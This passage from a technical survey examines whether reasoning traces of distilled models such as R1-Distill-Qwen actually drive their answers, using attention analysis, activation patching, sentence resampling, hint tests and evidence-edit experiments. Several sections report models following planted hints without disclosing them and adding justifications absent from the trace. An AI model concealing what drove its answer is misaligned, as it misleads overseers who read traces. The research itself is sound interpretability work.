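| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 95.4 | 84.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 95.6 | 86.8 |

The smallest model probably has the highest scores because the scores don't cover the whole benchmark. Zhang and colleagues discarded every output that reached 10,000 tokens without finishing or that lacked the expected format, and they compared only problems for which both versions survived. In the random runs, this left 355 of the 500 problems for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They discarded 127 of that model's outputs with a trace and 35 without one. If they had counted unusable outputs as wrong, the model could have scored at most 74.6 percent with traces. The gain therefore applies to problems on which the trace finishes.

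The prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning in both conditions, so a model without a trace could still work through the problem in its answer. The experiment therefore compares a lot of written reasoning with a little.

The researchers repeated the comparison on WildBench, a collection of real user requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. Traces helped in nearly all categories, and again helped the students more than DeepSeek-R1, which gained only slightly overall. One category covers coding and data analysis, but the judge read the answers without running tests on them, so the result is weak evidence of whether the programs worked.

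Removing the whole trace cannot show which part of it mattered, or whether its content mattered at all. The maze models in the previous section gained even from traces that belonged to other mazes. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, kept the trace and planted a sentence in it. They asked for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which nearly always include Einstein. The planted sentence was an instruction to leave him out, with either a mild reason (propaganda has misused his name) or an absurd one (hatred of humans). The model then continued the trace and answered. The table gives the percentage of answers that still contained the expected item, over 50 questions with 100 answers each.

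| Model | Nothing planted | Mild reason | Absurd reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 13.9 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8 | 7.1 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7 | 43.6 | 26.4 |

Of the three models, only Qwen3-8B is distilled. It followed the planted sentence more often than DeepSeek-R1 did, but so did the much larger Qwen3-235B, so distillation may not be the reason. In all three models, the planted sentence changed the answer in the direction its English meaning suggests. However, an explicit order to omit something influences the answer more strongly than most sentences a model writes for itself, and these questions have no correct answer that might limit that influence.

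### Attention from the answer to the trace

A language model of this kind is a stack of layers. For each token it holds a list of numbers, the activations, which every layer updates. Attention is the operation that moves information from one token to another. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head gives a weight to the current token and every earlier one:

$$w_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}$$

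The head computes the vector $q_i$ from the activations of the current token $i$ and the vector $k_j$ from those of token $j$. Each vector has $d$ entries. The weights add up to 1. The head mixes information from all these tokens in proportion to their weights and adds the result to the current token's activations. Anyone who runs the model can read the weights.

Zhang and colleagues measured how attention from the answer tokens is distributed. Averaged over all heads, the largest share went to other parts of the answer, but a substantial share went to the trace. The think tags received almost none, so they probably mark a boundary rather than store a summary of the trace. The question also received little, perhaps because it is short and far from the answer.

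They then ranked the heads by how much weight each gave to the trace while the model wrote the answer. The top ten are mostly in the middle layers (layers 14 to 22 in the 7B model), and the researchers call them Reasoning-Focus Heads. A few heads in the earliest layers also ranked highly, but that is because they spread their weight almost evenly over the text, and the trace is the longest part of it.

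In many of the plotted examples, a Reasoning-Focus Head attends to the beginning of the trace when the answer begins, and its attention moves forward through the trace as the answer continues. Its attention often stops near a "wait" or an "alternatively". This pattern would be expected if the answer restates the trace's solution step by step. Some plots show several such tracks side by side, which may correspond to alternative solutions or checks.

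### The lost constant

Zhang and colleagues suggest that these heads could help to debug a trace. Their example is a MATH-500 problem that R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B got wrong. The task is to simplify

$$4(3r^3+5r-6)-6(2r^3-r^2+4r)$$

and to write the result in the form $Ar^2+Br+C$. The correct result is $6r^2-4r-24$. The trace expands both brackets correctly, including the $-24$. It cancels the $r^3$ terms, combines the $r$ terms, and gives the total as $0r^3+6r^2-4r$, with the remark "But 0r^3 is just 0, so we can ignore that." Soon afterwards it compares this expression with the required form and states "C is 0". The final answer is $6r^2-4r$.

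The researchers examined the attention weights around "C is 0" to find out where the statement came from. Averaged over all heads, most of the weight fell on neighbouring words, which did not explain it. One Reasoning-Focus Head, head 2 in layer 16, gave the remark about $0r^3$ roughly five times the average weight. The researchers conclude that the model confused the zero coefficient of $r^3$ with the constant.

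The trace suggests a simpler explanation. The model dropped the $-24$ when it collected the terms, writing $0r^3+6r^2-4r$ before both the remark and "C is 0". The conclusion $C=0$ follows correctly from that expression. A careful reader can find the line with the mistake without attention weights.

A reader cannot tell from the text why the model left the number out. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues mention that the Reasoning-Focus Heads also attended to the $-24$ when the model wrote "C is 0", so the correct value was available but had no effect. They suspect the feedforward network, which processes each token separately after attention in every layer, but they did not test this.

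They also did not delete the remark about $0r^3$ to see whether "C is 0" would disappear. A high attention weight shows only that a head passed information from one token to another, and later layers may ignore or overwrite that information.

### Activation patching

Activation patching tests for influence by copying activations from one run of the model into another. It needs two texts that are as similar as possible but lead to different answers. Zhang and colleagues used pairs of questions such as "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?" and the same question about a hexagon. By convention one text is called "clean" and the other "corrupted", although both questions are perfectly sensible. Here the pentagon question is the clean one. The procedure has five steps:

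1. The model writes a trace and an answer for both questions. The researchers give both traces the same kind of closing phrase, which states the choice, and pad the shorter text so that corresponding tokens are in the same positions.
2. They run the model on the clean text and save its activations.
3. They run it on the corrupted text and record how strongly it prefers one answer to the other.
4. They run the corrupted text again, but at one layer and one token they overwrite the activations with those from the clean run. The rest of the computation continues from the altered values.
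5. They measure how far the preference has moved, then repeat the procedure for other layers and tokens.

The preference is a difference between logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. If A is the correct answer to the clean question and B the correct answer to the corrupted one, then $LD=\text{logit}(A)-\text{logit}(B)$. A difference of 4 makes A about 55 times as probable as B. To compare different pairs of questions, the researchers normalise the result:

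$$NLD=\frac{LD_{\text{patched}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

The value is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the preference of the clean run. Suppose the logit difference is +4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 0 after patching. The normalised value is then $(0+4)/(4+4)=0.5$, and the two answers are tied. The tie is at 0.5 only because the clean and corrupted logit differences are the same size. With +6 and −2, a tie would be at 0.25, so the normalised value alone doesn't show whether the answer flipped.

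In the example that Zhang and colleagues plot in detail, patching the decisive token in the closing phrase of the trace raised the value to about 0.5 at most. This is a large effect for a single token, since the rest of the corrupted text, including the word "hexagon", still favours the other answer, but if both runs were equally confident, it would only produce a tie between the two answers. This is weaker evidence than one would expect from the claim in the paper's abstract that such changes "can reliably alter the final answers".

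The effect also depends on the layer. Patching the trace token works in the earlier layers but gradually stops working in the later ones, at roughly the depth where patching the last token before the answer begins to work. Apparently the middle layers copy the choice from the trace to the answer position, after which overwriting the original makes no difference. The Reasoning-Focus Heads are in about the same middle layers.

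One sentence in the paper describes patching from the corrupted run into the clean one, but the figure captions and the formula both fit the direction given here, from the clean run into the corrupted one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in their guide to the method that putting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while the reverse tests whether they are necessary to maintain it. The experiment on the R1 students is of the first type, so it shows that one token in the trace is enough to move the answer a long way, but does not show whether the model needs that token.

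The decisive token states the choice at the end of the trace, so the experiment shows that the model can read off a conclusion it has already written. The steps that led to the conclusion might matter much less. The sample was also small, with 59 usable question pairs for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 67 for the 7B model and 22 for the 1.5B model, whose traces often ran past the 3,000-token limit.

A single token is a poor target for patching in longer traces. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) describes a version of the method that patches every token in turn and averages the results by part of speech, because individual results are too noisy. The running time is proportional to the length of the trace.

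### Resampling from each sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied whole sentences in reasoning traces, mainly from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They chose ten difficult mathematics problems that the model solves 25 to 75 percent of the time and collected one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

A simple way to look for important sentences is to stop the trace after each one and force the model to answer immediately. Calculations matter most by this measure, because the answer changes as soon as their result appears. However, a plan made many sentences earlier may have already determined which calculation the model would do. Forcing an answer right after the plan misses this effect, because the model has not yet carried out the plan.

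Resampling lets the model finish. To test a sentence $S_i$, the researchers go back to the point just before it and let the model continue 100 times, each time with a new sentence $T_i$, a new remainder of the trace and a new answer. They also let it continue 100 times from just after $S_i$. The importance of the sentence is the difference between the two sets of answers:

$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\,\big\|\,p(A)\,\big]$$

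Here $A$ is the answer with the original sentence and $A'$ the answer with a new one. The condition $T_i\not\approx S_i$ keeps only the runs in which the new sentence clearly differs in meaning, since the model often just rewords the original. Suppose that 90 percent of the answers are "19" and 10 percent are "20" with the original sentence, but 40 percent are "19" and 60 percent are "20" with a different one. The importance is then $0.4\ln(0.4/0.9)+0.6\ln(0.6/0.1)\approx0.75$. It would be 0 if the sentence made no difference.

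One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which makes 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. In the trace, the model first works toward 20, and the share of continuations that reach the correct answer falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13, the model decides to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and the share rises sharply. Forcing an immediate answer does not reveal this sentence's importance at all. The model explains why 20 was wrong only in sentence 66, long after calculating 19.

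Across the 20 traces, sentences that make a plan and sentences that express doubt or change direction were more important than calculations and recalled facts. The pattern was similar in R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

One can use the same continuations to measure how a sentence affects a later one, by comparing how often the later sentence appears with and without the earlier one. In an example from Bogdan and colleagues, the model has to work out how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs for the page numbers of a 488-page book. It counts 48 fours in the units place instead of 49, and gets a difference of 89 instead of 90. It then writes "Wait, that seems quite a large difference", which raises by 0.32 the probability of the next sentence, where it says it will go through every step again. The added checking does not correct the error. Near the end, the model rechecks the fours in the hundreds place,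 which it had counted correctly, and goes on to a wrong answer.

Resampling takes a lot of compute. A single trace of 144 sentences requires about 14,400 continuations at 100 per sentence. The estimates are also unreliable when fewer than about ten of the new sentences differ in meaning from the original. A sentence can also seem unimportant because the same point would have appeared a few lines later without it. *Thought Branches* (2025), a later study, uses repeated resampling to measure how resilient a sentence is.

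Bogdan and colleagues also checked how well attention agrees with resampling. Some attention heads focus on a few earlier sentences of the trace. Those sentences tend to have more influence on later ones, but the correlation is only 0.22. Disabling 512 of the model's 1,920 heads lowered accuracy from 64.1 to 27.7 percent when the researchers chose the most concentrated heads, and to 37.3 percent when they chose others from the same layers. The concentrated heads therefore matter somewhat more than others, but the attention a sentence receives is a weak guide to its influence.

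A more direct test blocks all attention to one sentence and measures the change in the probabilities of later tokens. This separates the sentence's direct effect on those tokens from effects that pass through the sentences in between. But a model never has a sentence blocked in normal use, so some of the change may come from the blocking itself.

### What the methods could show about an error

The lost $-24$ is a good case for comparing the methods. Attention weights can suggest where to look, and in that example they led the researchers to a remark that came after the mistake. Patching would require a second run in which the model kept the $-24$, aligned with the first token by token. It could then show which layer and position are enough to restore the constant, but not how often the model makes this mistake.

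Resampling could show that, by letting the model continue 100 times from just before the line that collects the terms. If most continuations included the $-24$, the omission was a chance error at that line, and the rest of the trace followed from it. If most left it out, the cause would lie earlier in the trace or in a general weakness of the model. Continuing from just before "C is 0" would probably give the same wrong answer nearly every time, confirming that this sentence is a consequence of the error. Neither group ran this test, and even a clear result would not explain what happened inside the model.

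None of these experiments ran programs against tests. Of their methods, resampling should be the easiest to apply to code, since the share of continuations that pass the tests can replace the share of correct answers. In the `second_largest` example, where the trace removes duplicates and the program doesn't, resampling should start right after the closing tag. If 95 of 100 new programs removed the duplicates, the faulty one was an unlucky sample. If only 10 did, the model would be failing to use its own trace, and it would make more sense to look for the cause there than in the reasoning about the task.

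### Reasoning or stored state?

Kambhampati and colleagues object to reading a trace as the model's thinking, but they make an exception for research on how the tokens help the model, and they name *Thought Anchors* as an example. They argue only that a trace need not be meaningful, and that any meaning a reader finds may be a coincidence resulting from training on human text.

As an alternative, they suggest viewing the trace as an addition that the model has learned to make to its own prompt. For a task $T$, there may be some extra text $PA$ that makes a correct solution more likely:

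$$P(\text{Sol}(\text{LLM}(T+PA),T))>P(\text{Sol}(\text{LLM}(T),T))$$

Here $\text{LLM}(x)$ is the model's output for the input $x$, and $\text{Sol}(y,T)$ means that $y$ solves the task. The extra text can work without making sense to a person. For example, researchers have found meaningless strings that get a model to ignore its safety training when added to a prompt. Kambhampati and colleagues recommend checking the solution instead of relying on the trace, citing their own experiment in which people who saw a trace were more likely to accept a wrong answer.

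Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, agree that a trace is not a faithful explanation, and describe it as the stored state of a computation. They compare the model to a person who solves a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds, and who can only read the board and add one word in that time. The board has to hold everything the person needs to continue, but it doesn't have to record how they worked it out. A language model is in a similar position, because only the text passes from one step to the next. (The software also keeps activations in memory, but only to save time, as the model could recompute them from the text.)

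Their example is a program that writes down the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and so on), computing each from all the earlier ones. The program needs the 14 to get to 42, but the list doesn't explain how it computed 42. A different program could write down only every other number and recompute the missing ones when it needs them. Another could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 when it reads the list. A trace might likewise leave out most of the computation, or the model might use words in the trace differently from how a reader would understand them.

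The effects of suppression, planted sentences and patching are compatible with both positions, since both accept that the tokens influence the answer. These results count against the view that the model adds the trace only as decoration after settling on an answer.

There is good evidence that traces leave things out. The algebra trace contains the $-24$ and then a total without it, with no step that explains the loss. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers removed the component that represents the answer from the activations of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 32B at the last token, then let the models continue. On average, about 16 percent of the answers changed from correct to incorrect or vice versa, although the text up to that point was the same. The effect is modest, because the figure was 12 to 13 percent for the Qwen2.5 comparison models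 and the paper reports only the strongest of four settings.

Newlines and punctuation marks can also carry information, though a reader would not look for it there. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) ran DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B on two versions of a prompt and patched activations from one run into the other. Patching the question recovered 11.3 percent of the difference in the output, and patching the newlines and punctuation marks as well raised this to 19.3 percent. A full stop looks the same in both versions, but its activations differ because the model computes them from all the text before it.

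There is less evidence that the words mean something different to the model. The planted sentences about Einstein had the effect their English meaning would suggest, and in the binary-digits problem, a sentence that proposed a conversion led to a conversion. Levy and colleagues themselves consider it possible that training on human language inclines models to use words in their usual sense. Their argument for a private code also assumes that the trace can take any form that helps the answer. This fits a model trained by reinforcement learning on final answers better than a distilled one, which learns to write the teacher's English whether or not a sentence is useful. In a distilled model, sentences that don't affect the answer are probably a more common problem than sentences with a hidden meaning.

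The resampling results also suggest that the readable meaning of a trace is not entirely a coincidence. Someone reading the binary-digits trace would probably pick sentence 13 as the turning point, which matches the resampling result. But the same reader might be reassured by the repeated checks in the page-number trace, which ended in a wrong answer. Kambhampati and colleagues advise verifying the solution, which avoids this problem when deciding whether to trust a program but doesn't help explain why a program failed. To find out why, it is reasonable to start by resampling sentences that set a plan or change direction.

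## Whether a trace reveals what drove the answer

Resampling can show that a sentence in a trace changed the answer, but not why the model wrote that sentence. Sometimes the reason lies in the prompt, as in the earlier example where someone adds that a professor favours option C. If a researcher deletes the model's derivation of C and the model goes back to B, the answer depends on the trace, but someone reading the trace would still not find out about the professor.

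Let $h$ be the added remark. The probability of an answer $a$ is a sum over all the traces the model might write:

$$P(a\mid x,h)=\sum_t P(t\mid x,h)\,P(a\mid x,h,t)$$

The remark can affect the answer through the first factor, by making traces that argue for C more probable, and through the second, because it is still in the input when the model writes the answer. Both can happen without the trace mentioning the professor. To detect this omission, the researcher has to change the prompt, which resampling keeps fixed.

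### Hint tests

Turpin and colleagues introduced the usual method in 2023. It goes as follows:

1. The researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question and records the answer.
2. The researcher asks again with a hint that points to one option, such as a professor's opinion.
3. If the model now picks the hinted option and did not pick it before, the run counts as a switch. The other runs drop out, because there is no known influence that the model could have disclosed.
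4. A person or an LLM judge (a language model that grades text) reads the traces of the switched runs and counts those that mention the hint.

Suppose that a model switches its answer on 40 of 200 questions, and 25 of those 40 traces mention the hint. The disclosure rate is 25/40, or 62.5 percent. Some switches may be accidents, since answers can vary from run to run even without a hint. If repeated runs suggest that 8 of the 40 were accidents, the researcher can correct for them by dividing 62.5 percent by 32/40, which gives 78.1 percent.

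The test detects only causes that the researcher planted, because the researcher has to know what to look for. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models systematically answered yes to both questions, or no to both, and gave a coherent-looking argument each time. The prompts contained no hint, and a reader who saw only one of the two traces would have had no reason to be suspicious.

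### Early answering and step removal

Two other tests leave the prompt alone and change the trace. In early answering, the researcher forces an immediate answer after each step, as in the comparison with resampling. For a trace with steps $r_1,\dots,r_N$ and a final answer $a_f$, the result is a series of probabilities:

$$c_i=P(a_f\mid x,r_1,\dots,r_i)$$

If the series runs 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, the model favoured its final answer before it wrote anything, and the trace may be a justification after the fact. If it runs 0.25, 0.30, 0.85, the trace moved the model toward that answer. A flat series does not prove the trace is unfaithful, because a model could settle on an answer immediately and then give its actual reason. A rising series does not prove faithfulness either, since an unmentioned hint could have steered every step. Early answering can also miss the importance of a plan, as in the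 binary-digits problem.

In step removal, the researcher deletes one sentence and checks whether the answer changes. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, compute two figures this way. Necessity is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency is the share of steps that produce the same answer on their own. They combine them as

$$\text{SLRC}=\text{necessity}\times(1-\text{sufficiency}),$$

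which is close to 1 if every step matters and no single step is enough. On grade-school arithmetic, a model they call DeepSeek-R1-32B had a necessity of 91.3 percent and a sufficiency of 5.7 percent, for a score of 0.86. GPT-5.4 scored 0.02.

Basu and Chakraborty attribute such differences to reinforcement learning, and they list DeepSeek-R1-32B and a 70B version among the RL-trained models. But 32B and 70B are the sizes of two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which did not go through reinforcement learning themselves. If those are the models they tested, the result reflects well on distilled models and undermines the reinforcement learning explanation.

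Step removal underestimates the importance of anything a trace repeats. If the number 14 appears in two sentences, deleting either one leaves the other, and neither looks necessary. This may be why removing a step changed the answer of Kimi-K2.5, a model from Moonshot AI, only 1.4 percent of the time, even though the model solved 96 percent of the arithmetic problems with written reasoning and 2 percent without it. Step removal can also overestimate a step's importance, because a gap in the text can disrupt a model that didn't need the missing sentence. A necessity of 91 percent is surprisingly high for models that repeat and recheck their work as much as the R1 family does. Step removal can never reveal a cause that the trace omits, because researchers can only delete what the model wrote.

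### Instruction-tuned, RL-trained and distilled models

*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) combined early answering with a hint test and compared three kinds of training. It tested three instruction-tuned models (ordinary chat models prompted to reason step by step), two RL-trained reasoning models (Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B), and three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B). The multiple-choice questions covered everyday knowledge, short mysteries, graduate-level science and the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Earlier work had found that written reasoning helps little on most of these tasks.

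On average, the distilled models gave a different answer after the trace than before it in 65 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for the instruction-tuned models and 24 percent for the RL-trained ones. The probability of the final answer usually rose over the course of the trace in the distilled models, but mostly stayed flat in the instruction-tuned models. Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that distilled models depend heavily on their traces.

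The accuracy figures suggest a less flattering reading of the 65 percent. Here are the three 32B models with comparable histories, with accuracy in percent before and after the trace:

| Model | CommonsenseQA | LSAT reading comprehension | LSAT analytical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 87 → 86 | 87 → 82 | 34 → 36 |
| Qwen3-32B (RL) | 85 → 84 | 86 → 89 | 32 → 89 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 19 → 86 | 86 → 86 | 37 → 80 |

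CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so R1-Distill-Qwen-32B did no better than guessing when it had to answer without a trace. It is very unlikely to have lacked the knowledge, because Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct comes from the same base model and got 87 percent. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B also answered 86 percent of the reading-comprehension questions correctly without a trace. Most likely it had trouble answering the CommonsenseQA questions immediately, perhaps because its training examples always put a trace first. A random guess among five options differs from a later answer 80 percent of the time, so guesses alone would produce a high rate of changed answers. The distilled models do need their traces to perform well, but the 65 percent partly reflects how poorly they answer without one.

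The averages also combine tasks with very different results. On analytical reasoning, which consists of logic puzzles, the RL-trained Qwen3-32B gained 57 points from its trace, more than the distilled model did.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues used two cues in the hint test: a sentence about a Stanford professor's opinion at the end of the prompt, and a block of metadata before the question whose answer field contained one of the options. GPT-4.1 judged whether the model gave the cue as a reason for its answer; a mention alone did not count. The table gives the disclosure rate in percent, corrected for accidental switches.

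| Model | Professor, CommonsenseQA | Professor, GPQA | Metadata, CommonsenseQA | Metadata, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B (RL) | 40 | 42 | 68 | 44 |
| QwQ-32B (RL) | 42 | 41 | 72 | 33 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33 | 43 | 41 | 17 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42 | 46 | 2 | 0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 34 | 51 | 7 | 0 |

The distilled models disclosed the professor's influence about as often as the RL-trained models did, but the two small distilled models almost never disclosed the influence of the metadata. Their greater dependence on the trace did not make it a fuller account of what influenced them. The larger distilled model disclosed the metadata's influence more often, so size may matter as much as distillation.

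Lewis-Lim and colleagues also applied early answering to the runs that followed a hint. They expected that if a model followed a hint without mentioning it, the hinted answer would already be probable before the trace began. In QwQ-32B, the probability started high and stayed high, even in runs where the model acknowledged the hint. In the two small students, this probability often rose during traces that never mentioned the hint. The hint seems to have influenced what the students wrote, and the text then led them to the hinted answer. This is the first route in the formula at the start of the section, and the clearest evidence that a distilled model's trace can cause an answer while leaving out the reason for it.

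### Disclosure in other open-weight models

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the hint test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. Young lists all 12 as trained with reinforcement learning, some also with supervised fine-tuning, and none as distilled. The results are useful for comparison, but they don't measure models distilled from R1.

All the hints pointed to a wrong option, and the models switched to it in 10,276 runs. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the models disclosed the hint in 69.7 percent of these runs, ranging from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate for the full DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 percent. Disclosure was not strongly related to model size and depended more on the kind of hint. The models disclosed 79.4 percent of the hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key,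 but only 35.5 percent of those presented as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation.

These rates depend a great deal on how the traces are graded. Young also used a second method, which searched for phrases mentioning the hint and consulted a panel of three LLM judges only when it found none. This method gave a rate of 82.6 percent overall. For hints about a professor, it gave 97.3 percent, compared with 53.9 percent when Claude Sonnet 4 graded the traces. The phrase search counted any mention of the hint, and the models presumably mentioned the professor nearly every time, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 was instructed to judge whether the answer depended on the hint.

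Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh by one method and first by the other, although Young describes the ranking of the models as stable across the two. Differences in method also affect comparisons between studies. Chen and colleagues had earlier reported 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1, about half of Young's figure. To explain the gap, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge accepted more as disclosure, and that the hosted model may have changed.

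*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a second paper on the same 12 models, compared each trace with the final answer that followed it. A program searched both texts for words connected with the hint. In 10,506 runs that ended on the hinted wrong option, the words appeared in both texts in 32.4 percent of cases, only in the trace in 55.4 percent, only in the answer in 0.5 percent, and in neither in 11.8 percent. The search is crude because its word list includes "source" and "pattern", which can appear for unrelated reasons, and because it misses paraphrases.

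Most of the gap arises because the models that omitted the hint most often usually gave only a single letter as their final answer, which left no room to mention the hint. A few cases are more worrying. On a question about diabetic patients with urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1 noted a medical reason for option B in its trace. It then chose the hinted option D and supported it in the final answer with an argument about diluted urine that had not appeared in the trace. When a model adds an explanation after a program, it might be inventing that explanation in the same way, so the trace is usually the better place to look.

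### Evidence bypass

A trace can also mislead when the model ignores information that should have determined the answer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, studied this in models that answer questions about scientific papers. They changed one fact in a paper so that a different answer became correct, without changing the question. For example, if a paper reports an experiment with 12 languages and the edited version says 15, a model that relies on the document should now answer 15. If a model answered correctly with the original paper but still answers 12 with the edited one, the researchers call this evidence bypass.

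The student was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the teacher was a 30B instruction-tuned Qwen3 model. The table shows results, in percent, on QASPER, a collection of questions about natural language processing papers.

| Training | Correct, original paper | Correct, edited paper | Evidence bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 |
| Fine-tuning on answers only | 50.2 | 43.8 | 23.7 |
| Fine-tuning on teacher traces | 51.4 | 42.3 | 29.6 |
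| On-policy distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 |

Each form of training made the student slightly better on the original papers and worse on the edited ones. The bypass rate covers only the questions that a model got right on the original paper. Out of 1,000 questions, about 490 would qualify before training, and 98 of those answers would stay the same after the paper was edited. After on-policy distillation, it would be about 188 of 524. The share of the student's written claims that the paper supported also fell, from 69.8 to 57.0 percent.

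Bypass rose by about 5 points on the questions where the student, tested without the document before distillation, had the weakest preference for the original answer, and by about 20 points where that preference was strongest. This makes sense because on an unedited paper the student's prior belief and the document often support the same answer, and training on such examples cannot teach the student which one to follow. Xu and colleagues therefore trained another student on pairs of documents with different correct answers. It kept most of the gain, scoring 51.9 percent on the original papers, with a bypass rate of 25.9 percent. Showing the teacher the decisive passage worked even better, with 60.6 percent correct and a bypass rate of 14.8 percent.

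Xu and colleagues did not test code, and their teacher model was not a reasoning model like DeepSeek-R1. But a student model that writes code could fail in a similar way if a task changes one requirement of a well-known problem and the model writes the well-known solution anyway. An analyst can check for this with the same method, by changing the requirement, running the model again and seeing whether the program changes with it. The check works even if the trace quotes the requirement correctly.

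### Answers that don't follow from the trace

Some incorrect traces don't show where the answer came from. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, asked 205 models to count identical items, such as a row of the letter "a" separated by commas. They classified 697 incorrect traces from models with reasoning switched on. In 434 of them, or 62 percent, the model's answer could not have come from the visible reasoning. In one run with 37 items, the model wrote that it had checked multiple times and that the count was 36, but the trace contained no counting.

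Correct answers can also appear without the counting needed to reach them. Dai and Fan examined 80 correct answers for rows longer than the model could usually count, and 30 of the traces contained no actual enumeration. One model stopped its tally at 93 and wrote that it would "settle on 198", which was the correct answer.

The 434 cases are of several kinds. Some of the traces break off early and so cannot show where a number came from. In a separate classification of the 697 traces, Dai and Fan put 104 in a group where the model named a number before counting or described a method without carrying it out. In many of the others, the model counted its own copy of the row, which no longer matched the original. Some providers also publish only a summary of the trace, so the missing step may have been in the hidden text. Identical items are an unusually hard case for written reasoning, because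 a model cannot note which "a" it has reached. A programming task has many more features that can mark a position, such as variable names and line numbers. The 205 models include a few distilled ones, among them R1-Distill-Llama-70B, but the 434 cases cover models of all kinds.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) gives an extreme example from a model trained, as in the maze experiments, on traces that belong to other problems. In the word problem, each bass has 11 of one bone, each shark has the same number of another, and the question is how many bones a shark has. The model's trace assigns the value 0 to ingredients of canned peas and canned broth, but the model correctly answers 11. It must have worked that out from the question, because nothing in the trace is about fish.

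### Illegible traces

A trace sometimes can't show what drove the answer because it is illegible. Jose reported in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* that several reasoning models, including the full DeepSeek-R1, drift into gibberish. The finding for DeepSeek-R1 has not held up well. nostalgebraist reran Jose's code with a different company hosting the model and described the results in a LessWrong post, *r1 cot illegibility revisited*. The model gave three responses to each of 100 graduate-level science questions without answer options. GPT-4o rated the traces, giving higher scores to less legible text.

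| | Jose's run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces rated 7 or higher (%) | 20.3 | 0 |
| Incorrect answers (%) | 40.3 | 28.8 |

Both companies were supposedly running the same model. Since the readable version also answered more questions correctly, the most likely explanation is that the first company had set up the model badly. Jose replied that the new run was convincing and that the paper should have included a check of how well each company's version performed.

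Jose still thinks a model may find some use in text that people can't follow. In another of Jose's experiments, with 100 responses to each of 100 questions, legibility and correctness were barely correlated overall. That result is consistent with illegible text helping the model, but also with it having no effect.

The second run did not include DeepSeek's students, but it suggests a simple precaution for anyone who gets gibberish from one of them: running the same prompts on another installation before looking for a meaning. Unreadable text can also come from training. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* shows output from a model trained on traces with shuffled openings. The output begins with a jumble of words and punctuation, continues with well-formed and correct steps, and ends in the right answer. A student whose teacher sometimes wrote gibberish could presumably learn to produce it in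 the same way.

### Using a trace to look for a cause

Suppose a distilled model writes a faulty program, and in its trace it cites a comment in the prompt as the reason for its approach. The analyst knows that the trace mentions the comment, but not whether the comment influenced the program. A hint test measures the reverse, which is how often a trace mentions something known to have influenced the answer.

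Suppose, using the earlier numbers, that the comment is in the prompt in all 200 runs, it causes the error in 40, and the model mentions it in 25 of those 40. If the model also mentions it in 16 of the other 160 runs, the comment caused the error in 25 of the 41 runs that mention it, or 61 percent. If the model mentions it in 80 of the other runs, that share falls to 25 of 105, or 24 percent. The disclosure rate is 25 of 40, or 62.5 percent, in both cases. Neither Young nor Lewis-Lim and colleagues count mentions in runs where the hint had no effect, so an analyst cannot use their results to judge how far to trust a mention, which is a good lead but still needs testing.

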